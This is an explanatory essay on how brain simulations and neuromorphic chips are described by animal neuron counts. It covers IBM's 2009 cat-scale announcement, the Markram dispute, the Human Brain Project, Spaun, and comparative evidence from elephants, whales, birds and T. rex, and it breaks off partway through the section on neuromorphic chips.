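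The animal names also referred only to the cortex. A mouse has more than 70 million neurons in its whole brain, so the "rat-scale" network had fewer neurons than a whole mouse brain. Modha himself wrote that the simulation was not a rat brain.

### The cat-scale announcement of November 2009

IBM announced the cat-scale simulation on 18 November 2009 at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work as part of a programme to develop brain-like chips. The simulation ran on Dawn, an IBM computer with 147,456 processors at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Modha (2009), in *Archives for 2009*, gave its size as 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cortex.

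*The cat is out of the bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports two simulations, one with 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses and the other with 900 million neurons and 9 trillion synapses. The announcement rounded each count to the nearest power of ten, giving 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. This understated the first network's neurons by more than a third and overstated the synapses in both networks.

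Both networks filled the same memory with almost the same number of synapses, but one had nearly twice as many neurons. The larger network had about 5,500 synapses per neuron, and the smaller one had 10,000. A team with a fixed amount of memory can therefore announce a brain with more neurons by giving each neuron fewer connections.

IBM also made the simulation sound faster than it was. In a press release, IBM (2009) called the run "the first near real-time cortical simulation" of its size, but Modha wrote on his own page that it ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. *IBM Unveils a New Brain Simulator* (Adee, 2009, *IEEE Spectrum*) reported that Dawn needed 500 seconds to simulate 5 seconds of activity and used 1.4 megawatts, about 70,000 times the power of a human brain.

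For a demonstration, the team stimulated the network with a pattern in the shape of the IBM logo and filmed the activity as it spread from one layer and region to the next. Modha warned that the network was not learning the logo. The team then took the kinds of measurements neuroscientists take from living brains, including the overall electrical activity and the voltage inside single cells. Modha called the way the activity spread remarkably similar to the pattern in real brains. In other runs the network alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep or quiet waking.

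These results show that the model's activity was realistic in some respects. They are weak evidence that the model was organised like a cat's brain, because randomly wired networks can also produce waves and rhythms, and Izhikevich had seen rhythms in a network that could not learn. IBM based much of one network's wiring on statistics about the circuitry of cat cortex, and connected the neurons in the other by simple probabilities. The two networks also differed in the number of neurons and the number of synapses per neuron, so comparing them could not have isolated the effect of the wiring.

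Nobody could have tested the network on anything a cat does, because it had no eyes, ears or muscles, real or simulated. Modha wrote that the rat-scale simulation "does not sniff cheese" and the cat-scale one "does not chase the rat". He explained that neuroscience could not yet provide a recipe for wiring up a system that thinks, but he hoped that a network with many of the right ingredients would help researchers find one. He told Adee that the team next wanted to demonstrate perception, planning and navigation in virtual environments.

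The day after the announcement, the paper won a Gordon Bell Prize, an award for achievements in high-performance computing. It won in the special category, for new techniques that improved performance on a real application (Vu 2009, *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*). The prize was for how the program used the computer and did not depend on whether the network resembled a cat's brain.

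### Markram's letter

Five days after the announcement, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and sent copies to reporters. Markram led Blue Brain, a project to simulate brain tissue in fine biological detail. It had started in 2005 as a partnership with IBM and ran on an earlier model of the same supercomputer, so he was both an expert and a competitor. He called the announcement a "scam", a "hoax" and a "PR stunt", according to Silicon UK's *Expert Scratches Holes In IBM Cat Brain Claims*.

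Markram's main charge was that IBM had deceived the public. He wrote that no qualified neuroscientist would agree that the simulation was even close to a cat's brain, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical" Hoax*. The charge is too strong against Modha, who corrected every journalist who interviewed him, insisting on "cat-scale" rather than "cat", according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). It has more force against IBM, whose press release called the work progress towards a computer with the brain's abilities for "sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition". Many readers would naturally connect those abilities with the cat, as Discover did in its headline, *IBM's Billion-Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower*. In 2011 Scientific American ran the headline *IBM Simulates 4.5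 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain*.

He also objected that the simulated neurons were far too simple. IBM's model used point neurons, each consisting of a cell body and a simplified spike. Blue Brain's neurons had branches, which the program divided into hundreds of small electrical compartments, and many kinds of ion channel, the molecules that let charge in and out of a cell. If a living neuron does much more than a point neuron, a billion point neurons do not match a billion living ones, and the size argument fails even without considering ability.

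Markram also denied that the scale was an achievement. He wrote that any group with a large parallel computer could do the same, and that his own could do it immediately by loading "some network of points" onto such a machine, though it would be a waste of time. Izhikevich's run partly supports him, since it had over 60 times as many neurons as IBM's larger network and used 27 processors. But it was thousands of times slower than IBM's and had no plasticity, while IBM's program stored and updated about 9 trillion changeable synapses. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University who worked for IBM's competitors in the same DARPA programme, told IEEE Spectrum that he doubted other simulators could handle a machine that large. He was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 per cent between processors.

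Markram wrote in the letter that IBM's simulation did not reach an ant's level of ability. That is probably true, but he had not tested it, just as IBM had not tested its simulation against a cat. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that in 2009 nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water.

Markram also thought the announcement would harm the whole field, and he wanted someone to check Modha's work on scientific and ethical grounds. Such harm is plausible, since people may be less willing to listen to a field that has announced a cat-scale simulation with none of a cat's abilities, but Markram was making larger promises himself.

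### Whether more detail would have helped

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who models brains, described the two projects as opposite extremes in Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*. Simplified neurons make simulations faster but may leave out something essential. Detailed neurons may include it, but there is almost no end to the detail, and much of it is unknown. Sejnowski suggested comparing the two models to find out how much brain function the simplified one loses.

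He thought both had the same basic failing. Neither had senses, a way to move, a cerebellum, a spinal cord or an amygdala, which is involved in emotion. Their activity resembled sleep or epilepsy much more than the behaviour of a cat.

Sebastian Seung, who studies the wiring of brains, applied the criticism in Markram's letter to Markram's own project, Blue Brain, in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American. He argued that anyone can simulate many equations and call the result a brain, so Markram needed to show why his were different. Seung accepted that Blue Brain's neurons were more realistic than IBM's, but said the project had no clear criterion of success. A complete simulation could be compared with a real brain, but until then Blue Brain could not tell whether it was getting closer.

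Seung also objected to the simulation's wiring. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so Blue Brain placed synapses by chance where the branches of two simulated neurons touched. Researchers had already found exceptions to that rule, and he expected many more. If the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be wrong, however good its neurons were.

Markram's remedy therefore solves only part of the problem he identified. More detailed neurons make the simulated parts more like the real ones, but do not show that the simulation has the animal's abilities. A slice of living rat cortex in a dish has real neurons, with every branch and ion channel in place, and it does almost nothing that a rat does. Inferring behaviour from matched parts is the same step Markram rejected when IBM's readers took it, even if the matched parts now include compartments and channels as well as neurons.

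Adding detail can also introduce errors. Each ion channel and branch adds numbers that someone has to measure or guess, and a wrong guess can spoil the result as easily as a missing detail. Without a theory of how brains produce thought, neither Markram nor his critics could say when a model had enough detail. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist quoted by IEEE Spectrum, said that Markram believed the neuron was the basic element of the brain, but that the basic element might be something smaller, such as the ion channel.

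### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Four months before the letter, Markram had told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that his approach would produce a human brain within ten years. Fildes's BBC article, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, quoted him as saying, "It is not impossible to build a human brain". If the work succeeded, he said, a hologram would come to TED to talk. He told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a conscious machine that would talk back to him, and compared it with Pinocchio. On this view, ability would follow once the simulation was complete and accurate enough.

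Blue Brain made progress on small pieces of tissue. In 2015 it published a model of about 30,000 neurons in the cortex of a young rat. A later model had 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses in the part of the cortex that handles touch. It reproduced the timing of cells' responses to simple stimuli to within milliseconds, as well as the results of several published experiments on rodents. This is better evidence of realism than IBM offered, because the researchers set most of the model's values from measurements of cells and synapses before looking at how the whole network behaved.

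The model left out the rest of the brain, so the researchers replaced its input with artificial noise and adjusted ten numbers until the activity looked realistic. They also tried connecting the inhibitory neurons (those that make other neurons less likely to fire) to their targets by rules taken from electron-microscope images. This changed the network's activity, although the neurons were the same. Seung's worry about the wiring was justified even in this model, which had about 1/20,000 as many neurons as the human brain.

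In 2013 the European Union made Markram's goal the centre of the Human Brain Project, a ten-year programme with a promised budget of €1 billion. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, first published in *Nature*, tells its history. In 2014 Markram and two fellow directors cut much of the research on cognition, and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The project's board removed the three from control the following year. According to *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise*, the project then effectively presented itself as a software project that organised brain data and provided tools for others to build models.

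The project ended in September 2023, having spent €607 million without simulating a whole human brain. In 2019, ten years after the TED talk, Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* had already noted that Markram "did not succeed". Poor management may have contributed, so the failure does not prove that detailed simulation could never work. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist who took part, complained of a lack of integration: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain."

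The project did produce useful science. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions. They also mapped part of the hippocampus, which is important for memory, in a model with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They started a trial with 356 patients to test whether computer models based on a person's brain scans could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. The trial gives these models the clear test of success that Seung had found missing in Blue Brain, though they are far from cell-by-cell copies of a brain.

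The European Commission's expert panel was much more favourable than Frégnac. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) praised the project's atlases, simulation tools and online platform, and counted more than 3,000 publications. They described its specific objective as an infrastructure for collecting, sharing and modelling brain data, a much more modest goal than a brain that talks. The project did well by that standard, exceeding nine of its fifteen performance targets.

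Modha's forecast for the same year came much closer. He had said in 2009 that a human-scale simulation might run in near real time in 2019 on a supercomputer with a speed of 10¹⁸ operations per second and 4 petabytes (4,000 terabytes) of memory. In 2020, Japan's Fugaku had almost half that speed and about 5 petabytes of memory, based on the specifications in *CORTEX* (Lyu, Sato and colleagues, 2024). Networks with as many neurons as a human brain followed in the 2020s. Modha had extrapolated a computer's size from a steady trend in hardware, but no such trend existed for the ability Markram had forecast.

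### Two simulations of 2012

In October 2012 Modha's team ran a network with 530 billion neurons, more than a human brain has, and 137 trillion synapses (Modha 2012, *10¹⁴*). The simulation used nearly 1.6 million processor cores and ran 1,542 times slower than real time. The title refers to DARPA's goal of 10¹⁴ synapses, which Modha thought was probably based on textbook estimates for the human brain.

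Each neuron had only about 260 synapses, compared with thousands on a typical neuron in human cortex, because the team was simulating the design of a planned IBM chip, TrueNorth. The network had as many neurons as six human brains but fewer synapses than one, if the brain has the 180 to 320 trillion synapses that AI Impacts' method suggests. The team divided the network into 77 regions connected in the pattern of a monkey's brain, with random connections inside each region, and tuned it so that its activity neither died out nor ran out of control. Modha said it was not a realistic simulation of the human brain. In separate work, IBM used the same simulator for practical tasks such as recognising characters and steering robots.

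The next year, a Japanese and German team used Japan's K computer to simulate a network of 1.8 billion neurons and about 10 trillion synapses, roughly the size of IBM's "cat". Gizmodo's *This computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of brain activity* gives the number of processors as 82,944. This network had no behaviour to test either.

A much smaller simulation, also published in 2012, did. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada described it in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Their model, Spaun, had about 2.5 million point neurons, some 600 times fewer than IBM's larger cat-scale network. It saw images of digits and symbols through a simulated eye and answered by writing with a simulated arm. It could perform eight tasks:

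- copying the style of a handwritten digit
- recognising digits
- learning which of several choices brings the most reward
- repeating a list from memory
- counting
- answering questions about the contents of a list
- spotting a pattern in examples and applying it to a new case
- completing a sequence of the kind found in intelligence tests

A symbol at the start determined which task Spaun did, and nobody changed the model between tasks. Spaun also made some human-like errors. For example, it recalled the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

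Spaun could do these things because its builders started from the functions they wanted and calculated the connections from them. For example, two neurons can together represent a number x between −1 and 1. Neuron A fires 100x times a second when x is positive, neuron B fires −100x times a second when x is negative, and each is otherwise silent. If the next stage multiplies A's rate by 0.01 and B's by −0.01 and adds the results, it gets x. If it multiplies both rates by 0.01 before adding, it gets x without its sign. When x is −0.5, B fires 50 times a second, so the next stage gets −0.5 with the first pair of multipliers and 0.5 with the second. Both cases use the same neurons and the same number of connections.

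Real and simulated neurons respond less neatly, so the builders used many neurons with varied responses and let a computer find the best weights. If neuron i fires at rate aᵢ(x), the computer chooses the numbers dᵢ that make

Σᵢ dᵢ aᵢ(x)

as close as possible to the wanted function f(x), by minimising the squared error over the whole range of x. Each neuron j in the next group has a preferred direction eⱼ, which says whether it responds to high or low values, and a sensitivity αⱼ. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is then

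wᵢⱼ = αⱼ eⱼ dᵢ

In Spaun, x was usually a list of hundreds of numbers that stood for something like "a 4 in third place". The builders broke each task into operations on such lists and calculated the weights for every operation. They trained the part that recognised images on handwritten digits instead.

In this method, larger groups of neurons compute a function more accurately because the noise in individual neurons averages out. Longer lists of numbers also need more neurons. But the weights determine which function the network computes. Anne Churchland, a neuroscientist quoted in Futurism's *Oversold Science*, made a similar point about the Human Brain Project. She said she could do her work with models of hundreds of thousands of neurons, and that it was unclear what 70 billion would add.

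Spaun performs these eight tasks with far fewer neurons than a cat has, so the tasks don't require a cat's neuron count. This is much weaker evidence about how many neurons a cat needs. An ordinary computer program could do all eight tasks with no neurons at all, and Spaun could not learn new ones. Its connections changed only in the task that involved reward, and its builders had to work out in advance how to do the rest. To model a cat's brain in the same way, they would first need to know what it computes, which is the recipe Modha said neuroscience did not have.

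## Neuron counts and ability across animals, 2005 to 2024

By using animal names, IBM implied that a cat's abilities are related to how many neurons it has. Biologists can test that idea by counting neurons in many species and comparing how well the animals solve problems. The size argument is strongest for comparisons between animals, because their neurons are at least roughly similar. If neuron counts predict ability poorly across animals, they are unlikely to work well for comparing brains with machines.

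### Counting the neurons in a dissolved brain

For most of the twentieth century, biologists compared brains mainly by weight because counting cells was slow. The standard counting method, stereology, involved slicing a brain, counting the cells inside small frames laid on some of the slices, and estimating the total from those counts. Neurons are denser in some places than in others, so the estimate depends on where the frames fall.

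In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, neuroscientists in Rio de Janeiro, published a method of counting brain cells by dissolving the tissue first. They called it the isotropic fractionator because the shaken liquid is isotropic, or the same throughout. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) cut half of a whale's cortex into 148 blocks and used this method on them. For each block they counted the nuclei in four tiny samples and checked at least 500 nuclei for a stain that marks neurons.

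Suppose a sample of 100 nanolitres (a ten-thousandth of a millilitre) contains 100 nuclei. The liquid has a million nuclei per millilitre, so a block dissolved in 50 millilitres had 50 million cells. If 30 of 500 nuclei take the stain, 6 per cent of the cells, or 3 million, were neurons.

*Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* points out that the method assumes researchers have collected every cell and that every cell has exactly one nucleus. The method also destroys the connections between neurons.

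The new counts showed that brain weight is a poor guide to neuron number in distantly related animals. *How smart was T. rex?* (Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, 2024) compares a painted turtle, a short-tailed shrew and a goldcrest, a tiny songbird, whose brains all weigh about 0.37 grams. The turtle has 14 million neurons, the shrew 59 million and the goldcrest 164 million.

### The case for cortical neurons

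Brain weight never worked well as a measure of intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as a human's. Many researchers instead used the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Humans score highest, at 7 or 8. But the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a camel or a squirrel, and capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

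Herculano-Houzel proposed that the absolute number of neurons matters, whatever the size of the brain or body. Her counts showed that primates gain neurons unusually fast as their brains grow. The curves that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use are approximately

cortical neurons ∝ (brain mass)^0.93 in primates

cortical neurons ∝ (brain mass)^0.60 in even-toed hoofed animals and whales

Doubling brain mass multiplies the number of cortical neurons by 1.9 in primates but by only 1.5 in hoofed animals and whales. A large primate brain therefore has far more cortical neurons than a hoofed animal's brain of the same weight. Brain weight can be a poor guide to neuron count even among closer relatives. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* reports that, of eight carnivore species, dogs had the most cortical neurons but not the largest brain.

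On this account, humans are exceptional because they have the largest primate brain and therefore more cortical neurons than any other animal. In principle this is easy to test, because an animal with more cortical neurons than a human but no sign of comparable intelligence would be strong evidence against it.

### Elephants and the choice of part

The elephant was an obvious test, and the result depends on which part of its brain one counts.

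| Part | Human | African elephant | Minke whale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 86 billion | 257 billion | 57 billion |
| Cerebellum | about 69 billion | 251 billion | 54 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 16 billion | 5.6 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Everything else | 0.7 billion | 0.7 billion | 0.09 billion |

The elephant comes first by whole brain or by cerebellum, the human comes first by cortex, and the two are level on everything else.

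Before the elephant count, Herculano-Houzel had proposed that ability goes with the combined number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum. By that measure the elephant ranks above the human, with 256 billion neurons to 85 billion. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues then concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex, rather than in the whole brain, explains human superiority. They may be right, but the elephant count is not independent evidence for this conclusion, because they used it to help decide which part of the brain to count.

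The elephant's cerebellum has 45 neurons for each one in the cortex, compared with about four in most mammals. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues set it aside because they thought the extra neurons might control the trunk or process the very low sounds elephants use to communicate. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* gives the trunk explanation some support. The trunk contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. Relative to the rest of the brain, the cerebellum is about 15 per cent larger in African elephants, which pinch objects with the tip of the trunk, than in Asian elephants, which tend to wrap the trunk around them.

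Two mammals without trunks also break the four-to-one pattern. The brown bear has 37 neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, and the minke whale has 17. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the bear has lost cortical neurons because hibernation leaves it short of energy, and that the whale's extra neurons may help it process sound. They acknowledge that bats that navigate by echoes have the usual ratio, which counts against the idea about sound. Ranking animals by cortical neurons therefore requires a separate explanation for each exception.

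### The pilot whale's 37 billion neurons

Whale neuron counts were harder to reconcile with the theory. Researchers using stereology had estimated 13 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, 15 billion in the harbour porpoise and over 37 billion in a pilot whale, more than twice the human number. If the pilot whale figure was right, either pilot whales had remarkable abilities that nobody had noticed or the number of cortical neurons was a poor guide to ability.

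Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, who include Herculano-Houzel, found 3.2 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex, a quarter of the earlier estimate. They attribute the difference to sparse sampling by the earlier team, which examined 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain.

That does not fully explain a fourfold gap. A count of 215 is typically off by about 7 per cent through chance. Unlucky placement of the frames would not explain the gap either, because the earlier total requires an average of about 11,300 neurons per milligram of grey matter, and the densest of the new blocks had only 4,510. The two methods may differ in which cells they identify as neurons.

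The new team also points out that both methods gave similar numbers of other cells. This is a weak check because only about 2 per cent of the nuclei in the dissolved cortex came from neurons. Even if the stain had missed three out of four neurons, the count of other cells would have been only about 8 per cent too high.

The lower number still looks more likely. It is close to the 3.4 billion expected from other non-primate mammals, and in side-by-side tests on other brains, counts from dissolved tissue matched stereology when the sampling was thorough. Critics of neuron counts who had used the whales as a counterexample withdrew that argument in 2025. But nobody has yet dissolved a pilot whale's brain. The revised figure of about 3 billion for that species is a prediction from brain mass, and the minke result comes from one animal.

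If the new figures are right, the minke whale has slightly more cortical neurons than a baboon (2.9 billion) and about half as many as a chimpanzee (6 to 7 billion). Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues expect its abilities to lie between those of monkeys and great apes, if all else is equal, but they give good reasons to doubt that it is. The whale's cortical neurons have fewer and shorter branches than a giraffe's, so each probably receives less information. All of the whale's cortical neurons also contain a protein involved in producing heat, compared with only about 35 per cent in hoofed animals. So even among mammals, a neuron may contribute more to ability in one species than in another.

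### Ravens and the test of self-control

A neuron count is useful only if somebody has also measured ability, and comparable tests across species are rare. The largest is a 2014 study of self-control by Evan MacLean and colleagues, with 567 animals from 36 species. In one task, an animal learned to take food from an opaque cylinder through an open end. The researchers then swapped in a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food and hitting the wall. In the other task, the animal watched someone hide food in the same place several times and then move it to a new place, and it had to search there instead of in the old place.

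Species with larger brains scored higher, and absolute brain size predicted the scores better than brain size relative to the body. *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* describes the relation as strong and suggests that absolute size might matter because, as a brain grows, its neurons move further apart and the cortex may have to reorganise into more specialised modules.

Ravens were an exception. In 2016 Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to ravens and two other members of the crow family. The ravens made no mistakes and so scored as well as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about thirty times as much. According to *Bird brains*, a commentary from the same year, Kabadayi's team suggested that comparing numbers of neurons might resolve this paradox.

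In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues reported that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the brain that corresponds to the mammalian cortex. According to *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit*, parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium for every one in the cerebellum, and mammals have 0.26. Of the neurons in these two parts combined, the pallium therefore has about 62% in parrots and 21% in mammals.

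Neuron counts only partly explain why ravens scored as well as chimpanzees on the cylinder task. A chimpanzee's brain weighs about thirty times as much as a raven's, but its cortex has only about five times as many neurons as the raven's pallium, which has about 1.2 billion. The chimpanzee may have more self-control than the task can measure, since neither species can score above 100 per cent. Broader tests give that explanation only limited support, because *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results on a range of other problems. According to EarthSky (2016), Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the bird counts, acknowledged at the time that the link between neuron number and intelligence was not yet firmly established.

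### Innovation in wild birds

Laboratory tests may suit some species better than others, so ornithologists also count published reports of innovations in the wild, in which a bird eats a new food or uses a new feeding technique. One database has more than 3,800 observations from 204 journals.

Until recently these data favoured relative brain size over absolute size. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission*, a 2013 review, found that birds with large brains for their bodies innovate more, and that absolute brain size makes no difference. Ostriches, emus and turkeys don't fit a ranking by absolute brain size, because they have big bodies and fairly big brains but few recorded innovations. *Palaeognath birds innovate to solve a novel foraging problem* found that birds from the ostrich and emu group did innovate when given a new foraging problem, so the shortage of recorded innovations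 may partly reflect a lack of opportunity.

In 2022, Daniel Sol and colleagues compared neuron counts with innovation in birds. Birds with more neurons in the pallium innovated more, as did birds with larger brains in absolute or relative terms, according to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*. Their study is probably the best direct evidence that neuron counts help to predict behaviour. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues doubt that counts predict much, but in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) they describe it as the only study they know of that used properly measured counts and allowed for how closely the species are related. Twenty parrot species, for example, may all have inherited neuron-dense brains and a talent for puzzles from one ancestor, so treating them as twenty independent cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

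Sol's finding concerns only innovation in birds, and even there the data conflict. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found a correlation of −0.046, practically zero, between innovation rate and brain size in 144 species that people had introduced outside their native range. This does not refute Sol's finding, because the study used brain size instead of neuron number and introduced species may be unusually adaptable as a group. But it makes a strong general link between brains and innovation harder to believe.

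### Body mass and very small brains

Larger animals generally have more neurons, so the effects of neuron number and body size are difficult to separate. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body mass explains about 80 per cent of the variation in forebrain neuron number among mammals, 90 per cent among primates and 60 per cent among birds. Humans have roughly the number expected for a primate of their weight, and ravens have roughly the number expected for a songbird of theirs. Some of these neurons presumably serve the body. A male southern elephant seal has a brain of 1,431 grams and a female one of 899 grams, a difference that probably has more to do with the male's much larger body than with a need to solve harder problems.

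Body mass can't account for the differences between major groups, because a songbird has many times more neurons than a lizard of the same weight. Within primates, however, neuron count and body mass rise together so closely that a correlation between neurons and test scores is hard to interpret.

The evidence is weaker for the claim that an ability requires some minimum number of neurons. Pigeons have about a seventeenth as many neurons in the pallium as ravens, but with enough training they learn many of the abstract tasks that researchers use to test crows and apes. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes the suggestion that a "neuronal surplus may translate into faster and more flexible learning". On that view, extra neurons would affect how quickly an animal learns a task more than whether it can learn it.

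Honeybees have fewer than a million neurons, less than a thousandth of the number in a raven's pallium. In a 2001 experiment by Martin Giurfa and colleagues, bees saw a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and found sugar by choosing the arm with the same colour. They then followed the same rule with striped patterns they had not seen in training. Other bees learned the rule with smells and applied it to colours. Matching things that are alike evidently does not require a monkey's brain, although it had looked like a sophisticated ability when researchers studied it in monkeys. The same may be true of other tests on which ravens equal apes.

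### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species avoids many of these problems, because the animals share the same body plan and brain layout. If more neurons mean more ability, individuals with more of them should do better.

*Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes* reports that guppies bred for larger or smaller brains have correspondingly more or fewer neurons. Caspar and colleagues cite these fish as evidence that more neurons improve performance, but they also cite a study of laboratory mice that found no such effect.

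Scanners can measure brain volume in living people, but not the number of neurons. A 2015 analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points above average.

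A real but small correlation like this fits the modest version of the size argument, that a count helps to predict ability, but it helps little in predicting a particular person's score. Volume is also a poor substitute for neuron number. Among the five elderly women whose neurons Lent's group counted, the lightest brain had more neurons than the heaviest.

### Neurons in *Tyrannosaurus rex*

In 2023 Herculano-Houzel applied her argument to dinosaurs, whose behaviour nobody can observe. She estimated that *Tyrannosaurus rex* had 3.3 billion neurons in its forebrain, more than a baboon, and inferred that it had the cognition of a macaque or baboon. She speculated that large predatory dinosaurs could have made tools and passed on traditions.

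Estimating a neuron count from a fossil skull requires judging how much of the brain cavity the brain filled and how densely its neurons were packed. Herculano-Houzel assumed that the brain filled the whole cavity, which gives a mass of 343 grams. She then used the neuron density of certain living birds, because she thought predatory dinosaurs had brains of bird-like size for their bodies.

In their 2024 paper, Caspar and colleagues rejected both choices. Crocodiles and alligators are the closest living relatives of dinosaurs apart from birds, and in large adults the brain fills only about 31 to 42 per cent of the cavity. With that correction, *T. rex* had a brain of ordinary reptilian size for its body. The team fitted separate curves to living birds (leaving out the group with the densest brains) and living reptiles, where M is brain mass in grams:

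birds: forebrain neurons = 42 million × M^0.717

reptiles: forebrain neurons = 12.3 million × M^0.655

A brain of 160 grams would have about 1.6 billion forebrain neurons on the bird curve and 340 million on the reptile curve.

| Brain mass assumed for the same skull | Neurons at reptile density | Neurons at bird density |
|---|---|---|
| 343 grams (Herculano-Houzel) | 446 million | 3.3 billion |
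| 118 to 160 grams (Caspar and colleagues) | 280 to 342 million | 1.3 to 1.6 billion |

The choice of bird or reptile neuron density changes the estimate more than the dispute over brain size does. That choice is also harder to settle, because a skull preserves no trace of how densely neurons were packed. At bird density, the critics' own figures come close to the 1.7 billion cortical neurons of a rhesus macaque, so their corrections alone do not rule out a macaque-like count. The critics do not think such a count would show macaque-like cognition, and this is the more important disagreement.

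VocabFire's *Scientists Argue over Intelligence of T. Rex* (2024) reports that Herculano-Houzel stood by her research. In *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* (2025), Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues criticised both sides for oversimplifying and for paying too little attention to what cognition is for. They suggested that warm-blooded animals, which need much more food, evolved denser brains and better ways of searching for food. They also defended forebrain neuron counts as the best available brain measure for predicting ability in living birds and mammals.

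Caspar and colleagues replied in December 2025 that some warm-blooded dinosaurs kept small, reptile-like brains for about 150 million years. Jensen's team had cited 16 studies to show a close tie between neuron number and cognition, but Caspar and colleagues found that none had considered neuron counts directly. They accept that forebrain neuron counts are related to ability but call the relation too noisy to support conclusions about an extinct animal's behaviour. Jensen's team agrees that the dinosaur estimates are too uncertain for that purpose.

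Even an exact neuron count would not have shown what *T. rex* could do. Herculano-Houzel's group found 1.7 billion cortical neurons in a giraffe, the same number as in a rhesus monkey, but few people would expect a giraffe to make tools.

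## Neuromorphic computers described by neuron count, 2014 to 2026

Neuron count is only loosely related to ability in animals, but engineers and journalists still describe computers by the animal with a similar count. Since 2014 they have often done this for neuromorphic computers, whose chips run spiking networks directly in hardware. IBM's cat-scale simulation, by contrast, was a program on a general-purpose supercomputer. Most neuromorphic chips have room for a fixed number of neurons, so their makers can announce a neuron count before anyone has run a network on them.

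### How a chip stores neurons and passes spikes

An ordinary computer keeps its data in memory chips and moves them to a processor for each calculation. Moving the data can use a substantial share of the computer's energy, as Riaz explains in *Could brain-inspired computers run on the same amount of power*. A neuromorphic chip instead has many small processors, called cores, each with its own memory beside it.

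*Darwin3* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuromorphic chip from Zhejiang University in China. The chip has 576 cores in a 24-by-24 grid. One core manages the chip, and each of the other 575 can simulate up to 4,096 neurons.

A neuron on this chip is a short list of numbers in a core's memory. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the number that changes is the voltage v. At every time step the core goes through its neurons in turn and updates each one:

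v(t + 1) = p₀ v(t) + p₁ I(t + 1) + c₀

I is the input from arriving spikes, and p₀, p₁ and c₀ are fixed numbers. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds and steps of 1 millisecond, p₀ is 0.95, so the neuron loses a twentieth of its voltage at each step. If v passes the threshold, the core resets it and sends a spike:

1. The sending core looks up the neuron in a table of outgoing connections, which gives the address of each receiving core and the number of an entry in that core's memory.
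2. The sending core puts the address and entry number into a small packet of data, and routers pass it across the grid.
3. The receiving core looks up the entry, which lists the target neurons and the weight of each synapse.
4. The receiving core adds those weights to the targets' inputs and uses them in the next update.

The packet omits the spike's size and shape because all spikes are alike. A synapse uses energy for communication only when a spike arrives, about 5.5 trillionths of a joule each time on Darwin3.

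Storing connections takes much more memory than storing neurons, so designers compress the connection data. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small set of weights to every part of a picture, and Darwin3 stores that set only once. For typical networks of this kind, chips without compression need between 6.8 and 200 times as much memory for weights as Darwin3. A chip's synapse count can therefore include many synapses that share one stored weight, while every synapse in a brain has its own strength.

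### Room for neurons and trained networks

When a company announces that a computer "supports" two billion neurons, it is describing the room in the hardware. The figure comes from multiplying the number of cores by the most neurons each can hold:

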